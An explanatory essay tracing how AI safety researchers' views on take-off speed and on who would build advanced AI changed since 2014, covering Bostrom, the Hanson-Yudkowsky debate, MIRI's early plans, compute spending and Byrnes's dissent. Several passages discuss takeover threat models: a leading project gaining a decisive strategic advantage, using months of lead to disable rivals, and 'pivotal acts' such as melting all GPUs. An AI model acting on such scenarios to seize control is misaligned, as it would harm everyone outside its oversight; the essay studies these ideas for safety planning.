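# How the AI safety community's views on take-off and investment have changed since 2014, and why

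## What take-off means, and what safety researchers expected in 2014

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The term is used mostly by the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. They have argued about take-off since before 2008, because the right preparations depend on how it goes. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, contrasts gradual and sudden take-offs. In a gradual take-off, people can test weaker systems and involve governments, though no single actor controls the outcome. In a sudden one, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever owns the first system decides what happens.

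In the best-known arguments of 2014, one project pulled far ahead of everyone else, perhaps suddenly and perhaps with a small staff. Many safety researchers now expect large funded projects and years of useful AI products before any decisive system. Many also expect progress to become very fast at the end, once AI does the AI research. A minority still expects a sudden jump. Safety researchers disagreed more in 2014 than that year's most famous book on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, suggests.

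### Four questions inside one word

The question "How fast will take-off be?" combines at least four questions: how long the process lasts, whether capability jumps (rises far above the earlier trend), how far one project gets ahead of the rest, and how much AI has already changed the world before the decisive systems arrive.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A system whose ability doubles every week improves smoothly but still leaves everyone behind within months. A sudden jump in ability gives nobody a lead if five companies make the same discovery at the same time. AI could also reorganise the economy over ten years and then go from human level to far beyond it in a weekend.

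Common definitions tend to combine the questions. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, describes a hard take-off as abrupt, local growth over "minutes, days, or months", which answers three of them at once. *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), opens by contrasting "a breakthrough within a small group" with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and so combines the questions of speed and lead.

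The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful on this point. In the caption to the main diagram of take-off in *Superintelligence* (2014), he separates when take-off happens, how steep it is, and how much of the world economy takes part. He measures its duration from when a machine matches a representative human adult equipped with the tools of 2014 to when it reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present humanity. He distinguishes three cases by how long this takes.

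| Take-off | Duration | Room for a response | Projects taking off at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | People can try approaches in turn, train experts and negotiate treaties | Very probably several |
| Moderate | Months or years | Existing institutions can act, but nobody has time to build new ones | One or several |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Only preparations already in place count | Almost certainly one |

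The edges are soft: a chapter later, Bostrom lets a fast take-off run to weeks and a slow one begin at "many years".

Christiano's 2018 definition instead uses growth in world output. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. By Alexander's figure, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" take-off describes an economy growing faster than any in history. His definition also concerns what happens before the most powerful systems exist, whereas Bostrom's begins only when a machine reaches human level.

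Two people can expect the same events and still disagree about whether take-off will be "slow", because Bostrom and Christiano define the term differently. In an invented example, output doubles between year 0 and year 4 as systems below human level spread through the economy. A machine reaches human level in year 4 and strong superintelligence in year 6, and output doubles again in the last year of that period. Christiano would call this take-off slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate because the step from human level to superintelligence took two years. If that step took two days instead, Bostrom would call the take-off fast and Christiano would still call it slow.

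Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, scaled Christiano's test to any doubling time and searched history for take-offs that would not count as slow. These were cases where the economy doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and one, based on very sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. By this measure the Industrial Revolution was a slow take-off.

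### The community before 2014

Early AI safety research centred on two institutions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the field to both. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The community around them also included blogs, chiefly Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The work was largely theoretical, covering decision theory and arguments about how an ideally rational machine would behave.

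The idea of a rapid take-off goes back to the founders. In Yudkowsky's early "default scenario", the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would gain, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. A decade later, the institute's public position was milder. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) claimed there was "a good chance" that human-level AI would lead to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good used that term for machines designing ever better machines.

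### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question on Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They debated it again live in June 2011 (LessWrong, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*), and MIRI collected the whole exchange in a book of the same name (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the participants' word for a sudden local take-off.

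Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He observed that tools help to improve other tools all the time, and that the bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

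Hanson also used a historical example, Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could become a rapidly improving tool set, and he led a skilled team that set out to build it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson argued that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, rather than one key insight that Engelbart had missed. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would be any different.

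Yudkowsky's answer was recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursion, together with the way earlier wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better AI design improves the designer itself, while a better computer mouse only makes an engineer slightly faster. Hanson was not persuaded, and saw no reason to expect AIs to accumulate more advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

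Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on other firms' inputs narrow it, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, but the two disagreed about whether AI would have the features that let one competitor pull far ahead.

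Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about duration, though less sharply than the word "sudden" implies. In Alexander's summary, Hanson expected technologies to build on one another over decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky expected take-off to last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. A few years counts as moderate on Bostrom's later scale. Yudkowsky's preferred title for one of Hanson's posts was "Local vs. Global Takeoff", which emphasises who takes off. Hanson's forecast that the first human-level machines would be uploaded human brains now looks wrong, but his point about thousands of small insights does not depend on it.

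### Bostrom's equation

*Superintelligence* came out on 3 July 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's page for the book. Bostrom reduces the speed question to a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. A take-off is quick if people or machines apply a lot of effort, if each unit of effort improves the system a lot, or both. Bostrom concedes that the expression stays qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms.

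Bostrom then argues that recalcitrance may be low around human level. It is hard to judge how difficult the algorithms would be to improve, but a machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, and enormously faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Hardware may also be easy to add. If a system first ran on a personal computer, a project could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Bostrom uses the term "overhangs" for unused resources like these that a new system could absorb quickly.

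Optimisation power, meanwhile, should rise. Early in the take-off, humans supply most of it, and it grows as a promising system attracts money and researchers. After a later point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort to improve itself, so each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next.

Two worked examples show the effect of this feedback. In the first, recalcitrance is a constant k and the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I. Then dI/dt = I/k, which gives exponential growth, I = Ae^(t/k). In the second, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. A constant outside effort c then gives dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom picks c so that capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. Once the system adds its own effort, this becomes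 dI/dt = (c + I)I. From the crossover, where I = c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months. The solution goes to infinity at 18 months, so the assumptions must fail by then because of physical limits.

"Sudden jump" is an odd description of this growth, which is smooth throughout and takes more than a year, a moderate speed on Bostrom's scale. He offers both examples only as illustrations, and he allows that the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios. But the feedback argument by itself supports acceleration, which does not require a discontinuity.

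### Why one project might lead

In his case for a single leader, Bostrom compares the length of the take-off with the time gap between the front-runner and its nearest rival. For six strategically important technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with multiple warheads, he puts the gap between the leading country and the next at very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A take-off of days would be shorter than any of these gaps, so one project would finish before another began, while a take-off of decades would be longer than all of them.

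In between, the result depends on how fast capability grows at each stage of the take-off. Bostrom supposes that a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and that it starts six months before its rival. The two take-offs overlap, but the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover and could use those months to disable the rival. That would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one project control the world.

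He acknowledges that followers copy a leading project's work, spies steal it, and governments would probably seek to nationalise a project that looked close to success. But he also argues that an AI system is unusually cohesive, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. Still, most of the case for a single leader depends on a fast take-off, so anyone who doubts that take-off will be fast has much less reason to expect a single leader.

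He was largely uncommitted on how big the winning project would be. He thought whole brain emulation would need a large project. AI built without emulation might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and he did not rule out a lone hacker.

### Did Bostrom predict a jump?

Readers disagree about what *Superintelligence* argues. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) lists "a sharp, discontinuous jump in AI capabilities" as one of three defining features of the book's argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* also treats the book as arguing for fast take-off, and calls the idea that only one key insight might be missing "grossly implausible".

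Bostrom calls a slow transition improbable and writes that a take-off "will likely be explosive". He softens this a little by the end of the chapter, where he writes that a fast or medium take-off "looks more likely" and that a slow one "cannot be excluded". He does not say there whether he expects take-off to last days or years. The often-quoted warning that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" describes only the fast case.

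He is even more tentative about a discontinuity. He writes that if human-level AI is late because programmers lack one key insight, the AI "might leapfrog" from below human level to far above it. He presents this as one of several situations in which recalcitrance could be very low, and doesn't estimate its probability.

So Adamczewski's summary overstates what Bostrom asserted, though it is closer to what Bostrom's argument needs. The overhangs are large only if the machine reaches human level without having used them up. A commenter on a 2014 discussion of the chapter asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to becoming clever. The same goes for cheap hardware. If developers exploit each resource as soon as a weaker system can use it, little is left when a machine reaches human level. Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance therefore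 depends on there being few years of increasingly capable and useful systems before that point, which he did not argue for separately.

### Dissent in 2014

That discussion was a sign that opinion was divided. Katja Grace ran a *Superintelligence* reading group on LessWrong for MIRI, and in October 2014 it reached the chapter on speed. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace (2014) set out Bostrom's reasoning as ten numbered steps and added, "I personally don't think it holds". The step she found most controversial was that rapid progress before the crossover would either produce explosive growth by itself or mean that the crossover was near.

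Grace used Google to show how far off a crossover can be. If the company makes search 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback is tiny until a project produces most of its own inputs. Grace also looked at renewable energy to see whether surges of money speed up a technology, and found surprisingly little connection between funding and progress. That was only one field, and she said she had not examined it closely.

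Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014 in a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom", and again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he wrote, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He argued that to learn much better than everyone else, a project would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small project.

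Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, is the clearest example of someone who changed his view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he says he had long inclined towards Yudkowsky's view, partly out of respect and without thinking through the details. Early in 2014 a friend objected that computing power severely limits human-level minds, so advances would be slow and spread through society. Tomasik came to think a soft take-off "pretty likely". He revised the essay until 2019, so some of it may have been written after 2014, but he himself dates the change of mind to that year.

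He also answered Bostrom point by point. He accepted that funding might grow tenfold, or even fiftyfold, in an all-out arms race, but expected the race to start well before AI reached human level, since companies and armies would be unlikely to ignore an almost-human machine. Developers would give each system whatever text it could learn from, because even modest improvements can win a market. He granted that digital minds run fast and copy easily, and thought this was perhaps the strongest opposing argument, but he argued that any wealthy group not far behind the frontier could use the same advantages.

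Christiano, who wrote the essay "Three impacts of machine intelligence" in the same period, held a similar view to Tomasik's. Tomasik quotes his judgement that "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments" were unlikely to take AI to superhuman levels. Christiano did not rule them out. Years later, according to Alexander, he still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

The critics were insiders. Hanson was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, and Grace was working on behalf of Yudkowsky's. But none of this shows what share of the community held each view.

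Tomasik thought the two camps disagreed largely about how many people it would take to build general intelligence. Bostrom had suggested that a single project could contribute more to improving its own system than the rest of the world did, because most of the world's talent would be working on other things. Tomasik pointed to Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It took 15 people about four years to build, using tools that millions of others had developed, and it was a far smaller step than general intelligence.

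## Who would build advanced AI, and with how much money

In 2014, the AI safety community had no agreed answer to Tomasik's question of how many people it would take to build advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worried about AI longest, had planned, at least for a time, to build it with a small staff. Most safety researchers today expect the builder to be a company with several data centres and billions of dollars to spend.

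### MIRI's plan to build it

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it took the name MIRI in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its early work suggests that its people expected to build advanced AI themselves. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. In a video that was online by 2011, he said that somebody had to build a friendly AI, that "'Someone' is us", and that his job was to work out how to build one and then to "go and actually build one".

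In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build Friendly AI itself. When Muehlhauser discussed creating Friendly AI, he meant its creation by humanity in general, whereas Yudkowsky usually meant its creation by MIRI or something that could do the same job. The two men compromised when they rewrote the bylaws early that year. Under the new bylaws, MIRI's purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and it would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". MIRI (2014) described its founding premise as the idea that creating Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good, without specifying who would create it.

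Yudkowsky had a technical reason for wanting to build rather than advise. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting between him, Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two Stanford scientists, Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of waiting thirty years until an unrelated project had almost finished an artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks), then giving it results that would make the system safe. A safe design could borrow parts from an existing system, but he doubted that anyone could fit a safe architecture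 onto a finished one. The work didn't have to happen in "MIRI's basement", but it did have to happen in a project whose staff had, from the very beginning, been far more worried than anyone then working in AI.

If he was right, people who cared about safety had to build advanced AI themselves or persuade the builders early. Steinhardt doubted the premise. He thought that the more technical safety work researchers did, the later in a project they could introduce it, so they could apply it to a system somebody else was building.

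The others in the room were already thinking about larger projects. Amodei supposed that somebody, "probably in practice it will be Google", would match the visual abilities of the human cortex within 10 or 20 years, and he asked whether MIRI would be willing to use such a module. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a massive, untidy combination of machine learning methods, so MIRI's leaders didn't claim to be on it. Their small team would have had to solve a harder problem than its competitors and still finish first. That is much easier to imagine if one expects a late, sudden jump that more funding couldn't bring about.

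Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with the institute, made a different case for a small team around 2011. He expected a good one to adopt very high standards of proof and to recognise its own limits and biases. A main reason to keep it small was that its members could then stop and abandon a design they could not show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". A company with investors and close rivals would presumably find that harder. But Shulman was describing a team in which everything else had also gone right.

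Critics doubted that even such a team would know when its work was complete. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He objected, among other things, that an AI built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous to run, however carefully its designers had checked it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing against the plan since 2004, thought the problem was the theory. Even if the team produced new ideas as fundamental as Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, he could not see how its members could ever be confident enough that these ideas were final. He thought raising human intelligence first was a better bet. Yudkowsky had considered that option in 2008 and did not claim strong confidence that Friendly AI was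 easier or safer. He wrote that he might switch jobs if somebody found a better route through human enhancement.

### The dispute over what the plan had been

Wei Dai reopened the argument on LessWrong in 2025, saying that the race to build Friendly AI had been a mistake even given what people knew at the time. He wrote that MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world" in order to reduce the risk of human extinction. Much of the discussion under his post was about whether he had described the plan correctly.

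Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and wrote that in that time they had aimed to make technical progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), build a public research field around it, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He saw an enormous difference between planning to take over the world and advising whoever builds a very powerful AI to use it for a limited, protective purpose.

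Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered something closer to Dai's version. Her colleagues had privately discussed "pivotal acts", single interventions big enough to end the danger from other AI projects, such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, they told her that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. She also recalled that, unlike Christiano, MIRI researchers expected such a large jump in capability that a deliberately limited system, far less efficient than it could have been, would still outclass everything else. Without such a jump, a small and cautious project would have no obvious way to beat its competitors.

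Dai replied that he was writing about a debate more than twelve years old. He guessed that people at MIRI had differed in their intentions and that Yudkowsky had been the most eager to help build advanced AI. He later reworded the post to refer to a plan from around 2013. Habryka became more convinced that the strategic debate had been real after rereading some of the old threads.

Yudkowsky intended MIRI to build Friendly AI itself, at least until 2011, but by 2013 its bylaws had made this a fallback. MIRI's later intentions are harder to establish, partly because it kept much of its research confidential for four or five years.

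Habryka thought events had supported Shulman's view fairly well. MIRI pursued its confidential research, concluded that it would not work, and stopped. In December 2020 its leaders announced that they had become more pessimistic about the programme they had started in 2017 and were looking for a new plan. This is some evidence that a small organisation can abandon a favourite idea. But MIRI's research had not produced a working system, whereas Shulman's team would have had to give up one that seemed to work, perhaps with a rival a few months behind.

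### Bostrom's range

MIRI's plan fell at one end of the range in *Superintelligence*, which ran from a lone hacker to a very large research programme. Bostrom wrote that a self-improving AI might need insights gathered by scientists around the world over decades, but that one person or a small group might still supply the final idea and put everything together. This view accepts much of Hanson's point about thousands of small insights, but still allows a small project to win.

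In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013), Tomasik thought there was "a decent chance" that governments would build advanced AI first, because the armed forces of powerful countries would be unlikely to leave such research to the private sector indefinitely.

### How large budgets became normal

In January 2014, before Bostrom's book appeared, Google bought DeepMind, a London company with a few dozen researchers and the stated aim of building general AI. Press reports put the price between $400 million and somewhat over $500 million. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had spoken at the Singularity Institute's conference in 2010. DeepMind resembled the small, ambitious team of the older stories, and it chose to join one of the richest companies in the world.

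OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its backers, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, pledged $1 billion, and its founders said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Actual donations were much lower. OpenAI later put them at under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

According to the same account, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), OpenAI's leaders changed their minds early in 2017, when they tried to calculate how much compute (the calculation used to train or run an AI system, and the hardware that supplies it) an AGI might need. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. OpenAI published this account during a legal dispute with Musk and had an interest in presenting its need for investors as unavoidable, but what the company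 did next is consistent with it.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that Karnofsky then led, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years in March 2017. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and the foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The grant was about twice what Open Philanthropy had given in total by July 2022 to MIRI, which had once planned to build AI itself and had received a little over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's figures. But $30 million was small compared with what OpenAI's leaders by then thought they needed.

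In May 2018 Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, and his colleague Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*. They estimated the computation used to train well-known AI systems and found that the largest training runs, in which models learn from data, had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A doubling every two years, the traditional rate of chip improvement, would have given about a sevenfold increase. Most of the rest came from using more chips, and chips better suited to the work, for longer. The hardware for the largest runs had still cost only single-digit millions of dollars, so developers could increase computation much further by spending more.

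*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used a larger set of systems and found that training compute doubled about every six months, more slowly than OpenAI had estimated. Even at that rate, small organisations soon cannot afford to keep up.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company controlled by its non-profit, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which raised $124 million in its first funding round and $580 million in its second a year later. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also donated to MIRI, led the first round. People who worried about AI catastrophe were again trying to build advanced AI themselves, as MIRI had intended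 to, but now with outside investors and rising spending on chips.

The teams that built leading AI systems grew more slowly than the cost of building them. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a language model that became the basis of its early products, has 31 authors, about twice the number of people who built Watson. A few dozen researchers could still do the central work on a leading system if somebody paid for the computers. "Small team" therefore came to be a poor description of the old scenario, because later researchers had mostly stopped believing that a small budget would be enough.

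### What Cotra assumed about spending

By 2020, a forecaster could start by assuming large budgets. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as how much computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, to estimate the compute needed to train such a system. She then asked when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

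Cotra assumed that developers would pay $1 billion for the compute in a single training run by 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040, doubling their spending slightly more often than every two and a half years. She capped this spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest national economy. Her forecast doesn't rule out a clever small group building advanced AI, but such a group would have to wait for the price of compute to fall, while rich competitors could act sooner.

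Her figure for 2025 was somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent roughly half a billion dollars training Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Cottier and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that continued. Those costs include hardware and energy but not researchers' pay. Companies rarely publish their costs, so all of these numbers are outsiders' estimates based on chips, time and prices.

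Total investment has grown much more than the price of a single training run would suggest. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The total has probably risen since. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon now planned to spend about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

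| What the figure counts | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for one training run | 2025 | $1 billion |
| Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 | 2025 | About $0.5 billion |
| Cotra's assumption for one training run | 2040 | About $100 billion |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, from Tom's Hardware | 2026 | About $725 billion |

The last row counts capital spending, whereas Cotra's forecast for 2040 was for a single training run, so the row does not show that spending has already overtaken the forecast. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years, including Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and many of the AI chips will serve customers rather than train models. Even within a laboratory, one run is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and that the final training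 runs of its released models accounted for only a minority of its research and development compute spending.

The two kinds of spending are connected, though, because a company that adds $200 billion of buildings and equipment in a year could use a good part of its chips for a single training run. The four companies' plans for 2026 come to more than 2% of American economic output, over twice the peak share that Cotra allowed for one run. Investors are willing to put that much into AI infrastructure, partly because AI products already earn revenue. Cotra's assumptions for the 2030s no longer look extravagant, and they may turn out to be too low.

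### Byrnes's dissent

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, is unimpressed by this spending. In 2025 he defended something close to the scenario that most of his colleagues had dropped, in which a small group builds a superintelligence with very little hardware. He guessed that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance treated large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thought they were extrapolating from the wrong technology.

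His first premise is that LLMs will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them. By his definition, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow its revenue to $1 billion a year, all without human help. He stated the premise as a belief and did not argue for it in that essay, so readers who reject it have little reason to accept the rest of his argument.

Second, Byrnes argues that a much better method exists, because the human brain already uses it. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across some 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body, and it changed little between chimpanzees and humans. The same brain then invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet found.

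His third premise is about cost. Byrnes guesses, based on his views about what the brain calculates, that a human-level system would need about one consumer gaming GPU for both training and running. He expects training to take about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading LLMs of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². One commenter on the essay estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. At the same price per operation, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

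Finally, Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, the same step takes millions of person-years, by Byrnes's reading. He argues that LLMs become useful quickly by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn everything from scratch, so most of the difficulty would come before anyone took the method seriously. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it.

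If all four premises hold, it no longer matters who owns the data centres. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. He also thinks the people most likely to find the method are researchers who experiment with small models and publish their work openly, and that neither regulators nor protesters are watching them.

The third premise is the easiest to check. One commenter noted that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. At one byte per synapse, the system would need 100 terabytes, the memory of about 3,000 high-end gaming cards. The commenter admitted that matching synapses to stored numbers is a very rough method, and Byrnes could answer that most synapses do not need a byte. He also expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Even if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand,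 the run would cost only about as much as GPT-4's did, which many organisations could afford. His argument for a small budget could therefore still hold even if the system needs far more hardware than a gaming card.

### Would someone already have found it?

Byrnes considered an objection he associates with Christiano, that if a far more powerful method were available, somebody would have found it by now, given how much money is at stake. He conceded that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a large potential profit, but listed inventions that could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize. He thinks its proof might look simple once somebody finds it, as many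 proofs do.

These examples show that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, but not that they can stay hidden from an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, because nobody searched for a better suitcase on that scale. Byrnes's example closest to AI is the nuclear chain reaction, and he admits that physicists had to develop the theory before anyone could produce one. He answers that a missing piece of understanding about the brain may likewise be holding researchers up. His main reply is that the cortex proves at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered after decades of work.

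Christiano also objects that researchers usually have a half-working version of a technology before they have a complete one. A half-working brain-like AI should be worth a lot of money, which should attract investment and end the small group's isolation. The success of LLMs helps Byrnes's argument here, because LLMs can already do a great deal, and a new method would struggle to earn money or attention until it did something they could not. A crude brain-like system that might have amazed people in 2012 would look unimpressive in 2026.

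Several commenters doubted that the better method exists in the form he imagines. One noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard LLM architecture, had matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another replied that the alternatives might share a weakness, since they all learn in broadly the same way. A third found it odd to argue for a simple core of intelligence by pointing to the brain, which seems messier than any LLM. Byrnes's point about the genome partly answers this, because the genome limits how long the brain's initial instructions can be, though not how hard they are to discover.

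A further objection is that LLMs themselves will find the new method, so the big laboratories will make the discovery after all. Byrnes expects LLMs to help, as search engines and programming tools do, but not to do the work of a researcher. This expectation again depends on his first premise. If that premise is wrong, the companies with the most chips would probably discover the cheap method first, and would have the most hardware to run it on.

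Byrnes had written that Christiano thought Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that a small group would build advanced AI. A commenter checked the passage and found that Christiano had only listed this as a view Yudkowsky had often expressed. The distinction matters because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Large companies have built the best systems so far, which is strong evidence about the technology they use but weaker evidence about technology that nobody has invented yet.

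Byrnes has kept his main position since then, with some adjustments. In a February 2026 interview, he said he would probably not have predicted how much LLMs could now do. He no longer says they will "plateau", since chess programs also keep improving at chess. He now says they will always fall short in particular ways, above all in building new ideas on top of other new ideas for months or years. He suggests imagining millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new data from outside. Humans in that situation invented language, science and a world economy, and he doubts LLMs would.

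In July 2026 he added a note to the original essay about LLM developers' steady efficiency gains. He argued that these gains come largely from the models' dependence on data and compute, so they are weak evidence of how a brain-like system would improve. In 2025 he estimated that the new method would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", and allowed that it could take longer. But he expects to find out much sooner whether he is right about LLMs. An LLM that founded and ran a billion-dollar company by itself would refute his first premise.

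## A sudden jump or a gradual run-up: the arguments

Christiano's objection that a half-working AI comes before a complete one predates Byrnes's essay and is the basis of "Takeoff speeds", which he published on 24 February 2018. He thought safety researchers disagreed mainly about what would happen before anyone built a superintelligence, rather than what it would do afterwards. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, while many of his colleagues were planning for a world much like 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that he didn't really understand their reasons and hoped somebody would explain them.

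### Christiano's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so if many people are trying, somebody builds the worse version first.
2. A slightly worse AGI would have almost as much effect as an extremely capable one, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. Extremely capable AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

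If this is right, economic growth does not leap from 3% a year to 3,000% without spending some time at about 30%.

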